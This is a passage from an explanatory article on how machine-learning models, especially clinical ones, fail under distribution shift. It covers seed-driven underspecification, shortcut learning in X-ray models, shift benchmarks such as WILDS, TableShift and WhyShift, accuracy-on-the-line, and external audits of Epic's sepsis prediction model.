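In the last experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The versions varied in their random seed and one component of the network. The times at which staff order blood tests partly reflect ward routines, which differ between hospitals, so the researchers then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the versions differed more from one another. When two versions that differed only in their seed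 were compared, each had changed many of its decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

### When the test rewards the wrong feature

In all these cases, a model with the desired behaviour could in principle score as well as the others, but sometimes that isn't possible. Dermatologists often mark the skin in ink around a lesion that they believe is cancerous, and their judgement may use information that the photograph lacks. If it does, a model that ignores the ink will score lower than one that uses it. Training another copy with a new seed would not help, because the best possible model for the training distribution has to rely on this shortcut.

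In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a model to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems, one of which had a much higher pneumonia rate. The model's AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from both systems combined. Ranking the same X-rays by their hospital system's average pneumonia rate, without looking at the images, gave 0.861. Within each hospital system, where knowing the source doesn't help, the model's AUROC was only 0.805 and 0.733. At a third institution, it was 0.815.

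*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) investigated models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Research groups had mostly published directions for building their models, not the trained models themselves. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team therefore built a model representative of dozens of studies and varied it slightly to produce hundreds more. DeGrave pointed out that, because training involves randomness, the same directions could produce "a whole range of models".

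The team tested the models on withheld images from the original dataset and on a second dataset that represented new hospitals. *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts* (Imaging Technology News, 2021) reported that accuracy stayed high on the withheld images but fell by half on the second dataset. The article does not state which measure of accuracy was used, so the figure is better evidence that the drop was large than of its exact size.

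DeGrave and his colleagues used three techniques to find out what the models relied on. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output, sometimes picked out the lungs and sometimes text, arrows or the corners of the image. Such maps are only suggestive, so the team also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The altered images usually fooled the original models, so the alterations involved features those models used. The team also swapped the written markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and found that the models' performance depended on them. Changing the data made far more difference than changing the network's architecture. The team recommended that every participating institution supply both positive and negative cases, since otherwise a model can do well by recognising where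 an image came from.

Later work supports this emphasis on data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used classifiers that each respond to a single artefact. Image sharpness and contrast each separated positive from negative cases in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts that these classifiers cannot detect.

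Many real failures are hard to assign to one category. DeGrave's experiments show that the models used markers, but not whether they needed them to reach their scores or the markers were just easy to learn. If the top score requires a shortcut, developers must collect different data or accept a lower score. If it doesn't, they can rule out the unwanted behaviour with little or no loss in score. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, and its held-out performance stayed the same.

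Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Two types of model trained on the same data both predicted better survival at some more advanced cancer stages, all else equal, but in different ways. The researchers asked clinicians which features should only raise or only lower predicted survival, and used the answers as constraints in training. The constrained models performed as well as the unconstrained ones.

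### How much the seed explains

Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's average accuracy by 56 points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points. Even the best of the 50 copies probably got only about a quarter of the pixelated images right. The retraining experiments show that a held-out score does not determine a model's other behaviour, but the choice of seed accounts for only a small part of the drop under pixelation. The experiments also don't contradict the finding that models with much better test scores generally do better on shifted data, because they compare models whose test scores barely differ.

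D'Amour and colleagues argue that varying the random seed reveals only some of the underspecification. They conjecture that varying other more or less arbitrary choices, such as learning rates, data formats and optimisation methods, would uncover a much larger set of models that score equally well. Agreement between models trained with different seeds is also poor evidence of safety, since copies trained on the pneumonia data, for example, could all learn to recognise the hospital and then fail together.

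Another possible objection is that the copies differ by luck on a finite test. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found a way to separate luck from real differences. Let εᵢ be the share of copies that get test image i wrong. If each copy's errors on different images were independent, the variance of the test error between copies would be

(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

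Any variance beyond this, after a slight rescaling, estimates how much the copies differ on the whole population of images. For 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 points on a set of sketches. Jordan's result therefore confirms the pattern that models perform almost equally in-distribution and differ more under shift, but he does not explain it.

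Jordan also shows that picking the random seed with the best test score barely helps under ordinary conditions. Among 60,000 copies of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, the quarter that scored highest on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

Seed variation also complicates comparisons between models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) simulates comparisons in medical imaging where each method's score has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds. The difference between two methods then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, even with an unlimited test set. A method that leads by 1 point has about a 24% chance of being the worse one, and the lead must exceed 2.3 points to bring that chance below 5%. But Sanchez and colleagues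 took the 1-point figure from studies with between 16 and 188 test cases. By Jordan's reasoning, part of that variation is luck on a small test, which they already count separately. They acknowledge that they may overestimate the problem for large test sets.

### Larger models, more data and ensembles

D'Amour and colleagues tested models that are now old, but their comparison of ResNet-50 with BiT suggested that extensive pretraining raises accuracy under shift without reliably making the copies more alike. BiT was far more accurate on every corruption. Its copies varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast and on ObjectNet. All 30 BiT copies started from the same pretrained model, so the comparison leaves out any variation from pretraining itself. Jordan found that a larger model can be much less consistent than a smaller one, even without a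 shift. When he fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, the real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller and 2.08 for the larger.

The closest recent replication comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) used 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings to adapt six copies of a speech model built on a 2-billion-parameter language model. The copies started from identical values, so the seed affected only the order of the data and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. On held-out audiobooks, the copies' word error rates lay within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they spanned 8.57 points, and the copy with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice. On a separate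 set of recordings, the copies' error rates for Black speakers spanned 4.68 points, while the usual uncertainty interval for a single copy was 1.76 points wide.

With a language model four times as large, three copies spanned 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. The second figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 8.57, which came from six copies, because three copies would usually span a smaller range. Adding 500 hours of more varied recordings more clearly reduced the seed's influence. With 460 hours, the seed had more influence than the degree of audio compression, a major design choice, in 23 of 30 comparisons of fairness measures. With 960 hours, this was true in only 6. Quantity alone does not explain the improvement, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech had made the copies more different. The experiment could not establish how much of the benefit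 came from variety.

Some results show little difference between models trained with different random seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained language models with three seeds and tested whether they gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Across 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and model configuration, the median disagreement between seeds was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The few phenomena with more disagreement also tended to have lower accuracy. Judging which sentence is more probable is close to what a language model learns in training, so the models could still differ more on less familiar tasks.

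Developers can also train several copies of a model and average their predictions, which is called an ensemble. In the reproducibility studies that Sanchez and colleagues collected, ensembles varied 45% to 79% less between training runs than single models did. Those figures describe consistency on held-out tests, not accuracy on shifted data. If all the copies use the same shortcut, the ensemble would still use it. D'Amour and colleagues also warn that an average of all the models with equal test scores includes those that transfer badly, so it may do worse than one carefully chosen model. Choosing that model requires a criterion other than the held-out score, such as a stress test or a rule from clinicians.

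## Benchmarks that hold out hospitals, cameras and years

A model that withstands artificial changes, such as pixelated photographs, can still fail at a new hospital. To measure changes that occur in practice, researchers take data from several hospitals, cameras or years, train a model on data from some of them and test it on data from the others. The results depend heavily on what they hold out.

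### Rows, patients, hospitals or years

Suppose a dataset contains ten X-rays from each of 5,000 patients, taken at five hospitals over ten years. If developers split the X-rays at random, nearly every patient has images in both the training set and the test set. The score estimates accuracy on new images of patients in the training set. Holding out whole patients gives an estimate for new patients at the same five hospitals. To estimate accuracy at a sixth hospital, the developers must hold out a hospital. To estimate next year's accuracy, they must train on earlier years and test on later ones. A single held-out hospital is only one example of a new hospital, even if it supplies many images.

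Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches a model during training, which makes the test score too good. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (Subramanian, 2026) measured several sources of leakage separately, using recordings of the force under people's feet as they walk. The database has 306 recordings of 165 people, 93 of whom have Parkinson's disease. Each model received 1.28 seconds of a recording and predicted a 0.32-second stretch that began 0.16 seconds later. A new example started every 0.64 seconds, so neighbouring examples shared some measurements.

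The table gives the errors of three neural networks: a GRU, which reads the signal step by step; an MLP, a simpler design; and a transformer, the design behind most language models. Each error is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the training signal, so always predicting the average would score about 1.

| Test examples | GRU | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.123 | 0.146 | 0.144 |
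| Same recordings, no shared measurements | 0.139 | 0.157 | 0.160 |
| New patients | 0.196 | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| New patients from a study absent from training | 0.215 | 0.182 | 0.186 |

The GRU's error was 60% higher on new patients than under the random split. Shared measurements explain less than a quarter of that increase. The choice of split also changed the ranking of the three models, with the GRU moving from the lowest error on familiar patients to the highest on new ones.

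Subramanian then tested whether models predict better for patients they have trained on, even when the test recording is new. For the 54 people with at least two recordings, the GRU's error was 0.218 when it had trained on none of their recordings and 0.156 when it had trained on another recording from the same person. The other two networks improved less, by about 0.02 each. A baseline that repeats the last measurement, and so learns nothing about the patients, did not improve.

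The experiment does not show what the networks had learned about each patient, because a person's gait is hard to separate from the recording conditions. It also covers only forecasts of a fraction of a second in one database, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other medical data. Moving to a new study added only 4% to 9% to the error on new patients, whereas a new site makes a much larger difference in other data.

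### Tumour detection at a new hospital

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which every case belongs to a known group, such as a hospital, a camera, a country or a year. They write the training distribution as a mixture,

P_train = Σ q_d × P_d,

where P_d is the distribution of cases in group d and q_d is that group's share. In some of the datasets, the test groups have a share of zero in training. In others, every group occurs in training and the score is for the group where the model does worst. The table gives results for six of the ten, in percent.

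| Task | Test cases | Familiar score | Unfamiliar or worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours in tissue | A new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Finding wheat heads in photographs | New countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Recognising genetic treatments of cells | New laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Completing computer code | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |
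| Detecting toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |

A new place can be harder for any model. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. For the satellite, wheat and cell tasks, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included the test groups, and compared both models on those same groups. For tumours and code, the score on familiar groups comes from cases in the training groups that were not used for training, so the gap between familiar and new groups may partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

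These gaps do not show how often real shifts lower performance, because Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops. They also list real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including changes of location in images for self-driving cars and changes over time in product reviews.

The tumour dataset has 455,954 small image patches, cut from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to decide whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. It does in half of them, so guessing scores 50%. Koh and colleagues trained on three hospitals, used the fourth to decide when to stop training, and tested on the fifth, whose patches looked the most distinctive. Average accuracy over ten training runs was 93.2% on the three training hospitals, 84.9% on the fourth and 70.3% on the fifth. An evaluator who tested on only one unseen hospital could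 have measured a drop of 8 points or 23, depending on the hospital.

The score at the familiar hospitals probably overestimates performance on new patients, because the test patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) divides the data again so that no patient at these hospitals appears in both the training and test sets.

Another experiment suggests that much of the drop comes from the change of hospital rather than from harder tissue. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. One slide is a small sample of a hospital, so training on more slides might have narrowed the gap further.

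The gap in the benchmark's original results has since reappeared on the same slides. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a model selected using only data from familiar hospitals scored 96.6% at those hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two unseen ones. These results can be improved. Koh and colleagues report that training with artificially varied stain colours can close the gap on a variant of this dataset, but that remedy depended on knowing that hospitals stain tissue differently.

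### Surveys, hospital records and loans

Much of the data that governments, banks and hospitals use comes in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) collected 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks that use such tables in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. For each task, they held out a group, such as a region, a type of insurance or a set of schools, and measured how much accuracy a well-tuned model built from decision trees lost on that group.

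The median drop in accuracy was 5.1 percentage points. The largest was 34.5 points, for predicting whether students at new schools would answer their next question correctly. Accuracy fell by 22.6 points for predicting repayment of home-equity loans when the test applicants had a different level of estimated risk, and by 5.9 points for predicting readmission of diabetic patients who had entered hospital by a different route. It fell by only 1.3 points for predicting income in a new region. Gardner and colleagues selected tasks on which accuracy dropped, so their tasks, like those in WILDS, are not a random sample of real shifts.

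Losses tended to be larger when the frequency of the outcome changed more, with a correlation of 0.71. Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between the losses and their measure of concept shift, the change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, came to a different diagnosis. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five datasets from the US census and from traffic records, mostly with one state or city as the source and another as the target. They split each loss of accuracy into parts. Let r_P(x) be the model's error rate at the source among cases with input x, and r_Q(x) its error rate at the target among cases with the same input. Let S be a distribution of inputs that are reasonably common in both places, with a density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). The total increase in error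 is then

(E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P]) + (E_S[r_Q] − E_S[r_P]) + (E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q]).

Only the mix of inputs changes in the first and last brackets, while only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes in the middle one. Liu and colleagues found 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In their introduction, they attribute 80% of these drops mainly to the middle bracket. In their detailed results, it accounts for over half the loss in 87.2% of the pairs and over 60% of the loss in 70.2%.

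In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 had an accuracy of 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. They attribute 89% of that drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and income. When they added a column for how well each person speaks English, accuracy hardly changed in California but rose to 79.7% in Puerto Rico, which cut the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of the apparent change in the relation arose because the data lacked a relevant fact about people whose other entries looked the same.

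The two diagnoses conflict less than they appear to. When defaults doubled in the earlier lending example, the default rate in the high-risk bin rose from 25% to 43%. WhyShift's method has no separate category for label shift, so it would count this as a changed relation, while Gardner and colleagues would record a changed outcome frequency. The samples also differ. TableShift has only 15 tasks, and WhyShift's 169 pairs come from five datasets, so many of them share a source, a target or a prediction task. The 80% figure for these pairs should not be read as a rate for tabular data in general.

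### Why average scores are still useful for choosing models

A hospital choosing between two models only needs to know which will be better, not exactly how accurate each will be. There is good evidence that the model with the higher average score will often be the better one.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. If models had merely become fitted to the old test sets through years of reuse, their gains should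 have been smaller on the new tests.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that Taori and colleagues found similar trends in 2020 for ImageNet models on photographs of objects in unusual positions and on video frames. The paper extends the comparison to more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plots each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data.

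On suitably stretched axes, the points often formed a nearly straight line. The stretching uses the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The line is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + offset.

The line explained nearly all the variation for the rebuilt ImageNet test (R² = 0.996) and for satellite images from later years (0.984), but much less for wildlife photographs from new cameras (0.54 among models without pretraining). Training a model for longer, on more data from the same source, or with different settings moved it along the line and rarely off it.

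The line predicts the order of the models but not their accuracy at a new place. If the slope is 1, two models that score 90% and 95% on familiar data will score 78% and 87% on the new data with an offset of −0.5, but 61% and 74% with an offset of −1. The second model is better in both cases, but nobody can tell from the familiar scores which offset will apply. Lines fitted to earlier shifts help only if the next shift is similar.

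*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes a way to estimate the slope and offset without labels. The method measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on familiar data and on unlabelled new data. When these agreement rates fall on a line, the accuracies tend to fall on the same line. The method needs inputs from the new place and relies on an observed pattern. In the earlier example of the ring on the scans, the agreement rates would be the same whether the ring was harmless or a sign of disease.

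Miller and colleagues also derive a line mathematically for a simple case. Each of two equally common classes forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and standard deviation σ. A linear model with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). Now let the shift multiply the centres by α and the standard deviation by γ, and move the centres by β in a random direction Δ. Then

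Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖.

The first term is the same straight line for every model. The second term differs between models, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost at right angles to any weights fixed beforehand. The models therefore stay close to the line.

The proof requires a shift unrelated to what the models have learned. A change in a shortcut violates this condition because it moves the inputs in a direction that the models use. The round shape matters too. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the photographs.

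Even a good line can't separate models whose familiar scores are almost equal, such as D'Amour's 50 copies of one image classifier.

### Datasets where the line fails

Miller and colleagues found an exception in the WILDS tumour data. Among models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Varying the training images greatly reduced it but did not eliminate it.

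The WhyShift comparisons provide more exceptions. Liu and colleagues trained models with 22 methods, using 200 settings of each, and compared each model's accuracy on source and target data. The table shows how much accuracy their reference model lost, how much of that loss they attribute to a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and how well a line fits the accuracies of all the models.

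| Prediction and shift | Loss in points | Share from changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
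| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The line fits better in the last two rows, where the mix of inputs explains most of the loss. Liu and colleagues constructed the last of these shifts by sampling people according to age. Among the other six, the fit is not consistently worse when a changed relation accounts for a larger share of the loss. The taxi data have the largest such share and also the highest R² of the six. The division between kinds of shift is therefore a useful warning, but it does not predict how much the ranking of models will change.

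Gardner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data in TableShift. This does not necessarily contradict these results, because the figure combines 15 tasks of very different difficulty. If tasks keep their relative difficulty after a shift, the correlation will be high even if the models change rank within every task. A bank choosing a model for one task needs the correlation within that task.

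A poor fit means that scores on familiar data are a weak guide to scores on new data. A worse problem arises when models that score higher on familiar data do systematically worse on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this inverse pattern in several real datasets, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They point out that researchers commonly use accuracy on familiar data to decide which models to keep, which in these cases discards the models that would do best on new data. It can also hide the pattern from the researchers, because they never test the discarded models.

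### Searching for the cases an average hides

Models' scores on familiar data can also correlate positively with their scores on a whole test set but negatively with their scores on most of it. Suppose model A beats model B on familiar data. At a new hospital, A scores 5 points lower than B on 60% of patients and 20 points higher on the other 40%. A still leads overall by 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 5 = 5 points.

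Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such groups. For chest X-rays, it worked as follows:

1. They trained 1,800 varied models to decide whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, using images from four datasets, and measured each model's accuracy on held-out images from the same four.
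2. They ran every model on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth dataset, which came from a single institution, and recorded a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one.
3. They fixed a number of X-rays, S, and looked for the set of that size on which the models' accuracies had the most negative correlation with their familiar accuracies. There are far too many possible sets to try, so they gave each X-ray j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimise

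   correlation + λ × (S − Σ s_j)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. They used 60% of the models to choose the set, 20% to tune the search, and the remaining 20% to compute the correlations they report.

The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 X-rays, but −0.60 on a chosen subset of 55,000 (77%). An appendix gives −0.46 for the same number of images, with a standard error of 0.14. The negative correlation was much clearer on 50,000 X-rays, at −0.83, and nearly absent on 60,000, at −0.02.

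Salaudeen and colleagues applied the method to several other datasets. For each one, they report the largest set whose correlation is −0.3 or lower. The table uses the appendix figures and adds the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Test data | Chosen cases | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, chosen cases | Rank correlation, chosen cases |
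|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour patches, one unseen hospital | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tumour patches, another unseen hospital | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Sketches of objects | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. That is true for the X-rays and the comments, but for the second tumour hospital and the sketches the rank correlation is positive, so a minority of models with unusual scores probably produced the negative figure. The results are therefore stronger for some datasets than for others. The preprint says that the usual positive correlation "is often" an artefact of combining different cases, which the conference version softens to "can be".

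### Did the search create the pattern?

One objection is that a search through enough sets of X-rays will find one with a strange correlation. Unless one model is at least as good as another on every image, a search can collect the images on which it is worse. Salaudeen and colleagues ran several controls that address this objection.

Random sets of 55,000 X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, almost the same as the full data, so taking fewer images does not by itself reverse the pattern. This result does not answer the objection, because the random sets were not chosen by a search.

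To check whether OODSelect had simply chosen the hardest X-rays, the researchers also measured the correlation on the images that the models misclassified most often. The 55,000 hardest had a correlation of 0.84, so difficulty cannot explain the inverse pattern at that size. It may explain part of the pattern at smaller sizes, since the 7,500 hardest had a correlation of −0.44, compared with −0.98 for the 7,500 that OODSelect chose. The paper describes the correlations for misclassified cases as near zero, but for the X-rays this is true only at some sizes.

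The best answer to the objection is the test on models not used in the search. If the pattern had come only from chance features of the first group of models, it should have disappeared in the others, but it did not. The two groups were still related, though, because a random split puts close variants of one design in both. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the X-ray experiment with each family of designs kept entirely in one group. The negative correlation became weaker but remained.

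These controls make it unlikely that the X-ray result is an accident of which models the researchers trained. They do not show that it would recur with new patients, because the researchers held out models but measured the correlation on the same X-rays they had searched. A stricter test would be to use half of the X-rays to find a rule for recognising the affected patients, then apply it to the other half.

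Such a rule may be hard to find. The chosen X-rays differed somewhat from the rest in patients' sex and race, in visible medical devices and in the frequency of certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. These differences in frequency don't determine which patients belong to the set. For everyday photographs, the researchers asked AI models to describe what the chosen images had in common, but the descriptions were inconsistent. Picking the images that looked least like the training data did not reproduce the inverse correlations.

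The cause is also uncertain. Salaudeen and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence of shortcuts, and the pneumonia and COVID-19 models described earlier show that X-ray models do learn them. Differences in labelling could produce a similar result, because the five X-ray datasets followed different annotation guidelines. If the fifth dataset labelled some borderline images differently, models that had learned the original guidelines best would be marked wrong on those images most often. This would happen with unseen models too, so the test on held-out models cannot rule it out. Having several radiologists relabel a sample of the chosen X-rays under one set of guidelines would help distinguish the two explanations.

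A correlation also does not measure how much accuracy patients lose. It could be strongly negative even if the best and worst models differed by only a fraction of a point on the chosen X-rays. In an MIT News article by Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The percentages match the sizes of the chosen sets, but the correlations show only that models with higher scores on familiar data tended to do worse on those sets, not that the top model came last.

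The pattern may also be specific to models trained on these datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues tested general-purpose image-and-text models without training them on the task. These models' accuracies on the chosen X-rays correlated at 0.94 with their accuracies on the original four datasets. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness. Either both sets of X-rays were outside the models' training distribution or both were inside it, since the datasets are public and the models may have seen them all.

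## Audits of prediction models in hospitals

WILDS and TableShift trained their own models and tested them on archived data, but hospitals often buy a finished model and use it on new patients. Four kinds of study examine how such models perform, and some can show more than others.

In a retrospective external validation, researchers run a model on another institution's old records. They choose which records to include and may leave out incomplete ones. An audit of a system in use examines the scores the model gave during routine care, when some test results were late or missing. In a prospective study, researchers plan the evaluation before the patients arrive. The model can run silently, with its scores hidden from staff, or live, in which case it may change patients' treatment. A systematic review combines published studies of any of these kinds.

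Some projects use several designs in turn. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes an early-warning score built with data from seven hospitals in Illinois. The score was tested on past admissions to 21 hospitals in four other states, and then on new admissions to the same hospitals.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company whose software manages patient records, released a model that regularly updates an estimate of each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

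In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019 and measured an AUROC of 0.63 for the sepsis model. The table is calculated from their counts and treats a score of 6 or higher as an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
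| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. An alert could most clearly have helped when a patient with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged such a patient in 183 stays, or one for every 38 alerts.

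Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported at the time in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about what to count as sepsis, and when. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore reflects a new hospital, a new label and a stricter rule on timing, and the audit does not show how much each contributed.

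University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that isolated the effect of timing, using scores the model had already given to 77,000 adult patients. With scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model had partly learned to detect doctors' suspicions, which tests and treatments reveal.

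Relying on doctors' test orders to predict sepsis is a shortcut, but unlike the markers on X-rays, it works at almost every hospital because doctors everywhere order tests when they suspect sepsis. A model that uses this shortcut could pass external validation at ten new hospitals without giving doctors any new information. The evaluator also has to include only risk scores that arrive early enough to be useful.

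### An alert switched off in April 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the spurious alerts to a distribution shift in which the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Singh, who chaired the hospital committee that switched the model off, co-wrote the paper.

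*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted sepsis model alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily hospital patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

The missing patients explain part of this rise, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and many of the people who stayed away would have had low scores. But even if none of them would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%, so the remaining patients must have changed too.

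The patients may simply have been sicker. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their counts do not show that the extra alerts were wrong. Even an alert that correctly predicted a patient's decline could have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial infections. The episode shows that a change in patients can make a system unmanageable within weeks, but it is weaker evidence that the model's accuracy fell.

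### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can retrain on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four US health systems after each had retrained the model and put it into use. To compare the systems, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

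| Health system | AUROC | Score needed for an alert | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

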